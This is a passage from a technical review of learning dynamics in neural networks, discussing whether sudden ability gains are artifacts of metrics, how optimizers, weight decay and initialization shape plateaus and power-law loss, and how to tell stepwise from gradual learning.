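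### Jumps that come from the choice of measure

A common objection to claims that models gain abilities suddenly is that the metric creates the jump. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer and its errors are independent. As its accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. If only perfect answers count, the score stays near zero and then rises rapidly, even though accuracy per token improved steadily.

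This objection does not apply directly to the stages in the 3-million-weight model. Hoogland and colleagues measured losses and attention, which can change gradually, and found that several of these measures changed at about the same time. But they plotted their curves on a logarithmic time axis, which makes late changes look faster. LM4, the stage in which the induction heads form, lasts 8,500 steps, as long as the three previous stages together. On a linear time axis, their formation would look much less sudden.

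Even in a linear network, how abruptly a mode appears to be learned depends on the measure. The strength u of a mode follows a sigmoid, but ln(u/(s − u)) rises in a straight line throughout the plateau and the rise. Both measures are valid, since each is a function of the other. The saddle does not depend on this choice, because the gradient there is zero whichever quantity one plots. This is a good reason to define a dynamical transition by critical points, as Chen and Lau's study of the toy model does, rather than by the steepness of a curve. Nobody has yet identified a transition in a language model by its critical points.

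Measures can also hide changes, as the smoother accuracy curves did in Minegishi and colleagues' multi-head models. The objection therefore counts against inferring a mechanism from any single curve, smooth or steep.

### Adam, weight decay and the size of the starting weights

The formulas for plateaus assume gradient flow from small initial weights without weight decay. Developers usually train large language models differently, often with Adam or a variant. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient.

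An extreme version of this removes the plateau from the two-weight network. If both weights start near zero and move at a fixed speed v towards lower loss, then a = b = vt, and their product reaches s after a time √s/v. This time no longer depends on how small the starting weights were. A mode of strength 1 finishes before one of strength 4, which is the reverse of the order under gradient flow. In a real network, each weight contributes to many modes, so Adam need not reverse the order. But the example shows that the order in which modes are learned and the length of the plateaus depend on the optimizer as well as the loss. The analysis of Muon in the previous section led to a similar conclusion for linear attention.

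Weight decay ends the power law early. With a penalty of β, a two-matrix network never learns modes whose strength s is below β, and it learns the others only up to s − β. If the kth mode has strength 1/k and β is 0.01, the network learns only about the first hundred modes. The squared error then levels off near 0.01, with about half of it from the missing modes and half from the shortfall in the others.

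Large starting weights can also remove the power law. In the lazy regime with white inputs, all modes rise at the same rate, and the loss decays exponentially. If the inputs have unequal variances, the modes can learn at different speeds and produce a power law again, but without plateaus. A power law in a large model's loss is thus a sign that the model learns different things at very different speeds, but not that its starting weights were small or that it passed near saddles.

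The defence of the small models is that some of their results do not depend on these details. The overlap between many vectors in few dimensions follows from geometry, and Liu and colleagues obtained a loss proportional to 1/m in toy models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Predictions about the timing of steps do depend on the details, because they come from the equations of motion.

### How to tell hidden steps from gradual learning

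Learning in steps and learning gradually can produce exactly the same power law, so a smooth loss curve cannot confirm that a model learned in steps. Chen and colleagues' toy model without superposition learns without plateaus, and its loss falls as t^(−(a+2b−1)/a), where a and b set how quickly the features become rarer and less important. When b = a/2, the loss falls as t^(−(2a−1)/a), as it does in the linear network that learns in steps.

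These cases can produce the same total loss, so distinguishing them requires measuring the parts separately and looking at the shape of each curve. In gradual learning from a single matrix, a coefficient takes 6.6 times as long to reach 50% of its target as to reach 10%, however fast it learns. In the two-matrix network from the table, the ratio is only 1.2 for the first mode and 1.3 for the hundredth, because each mode spends most of that time below 10%.

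The work on attention heads is a start, but it covers only 16 heads in a small model, and one head can contribute to many skills. A test in a large model would need a way to separate thousands of skills and enough checkpoints to trace each one from the beginning of training. It would also need a measure that gives partial credit for each skill, since counting only perfect answers could make gradual learning look sudden.
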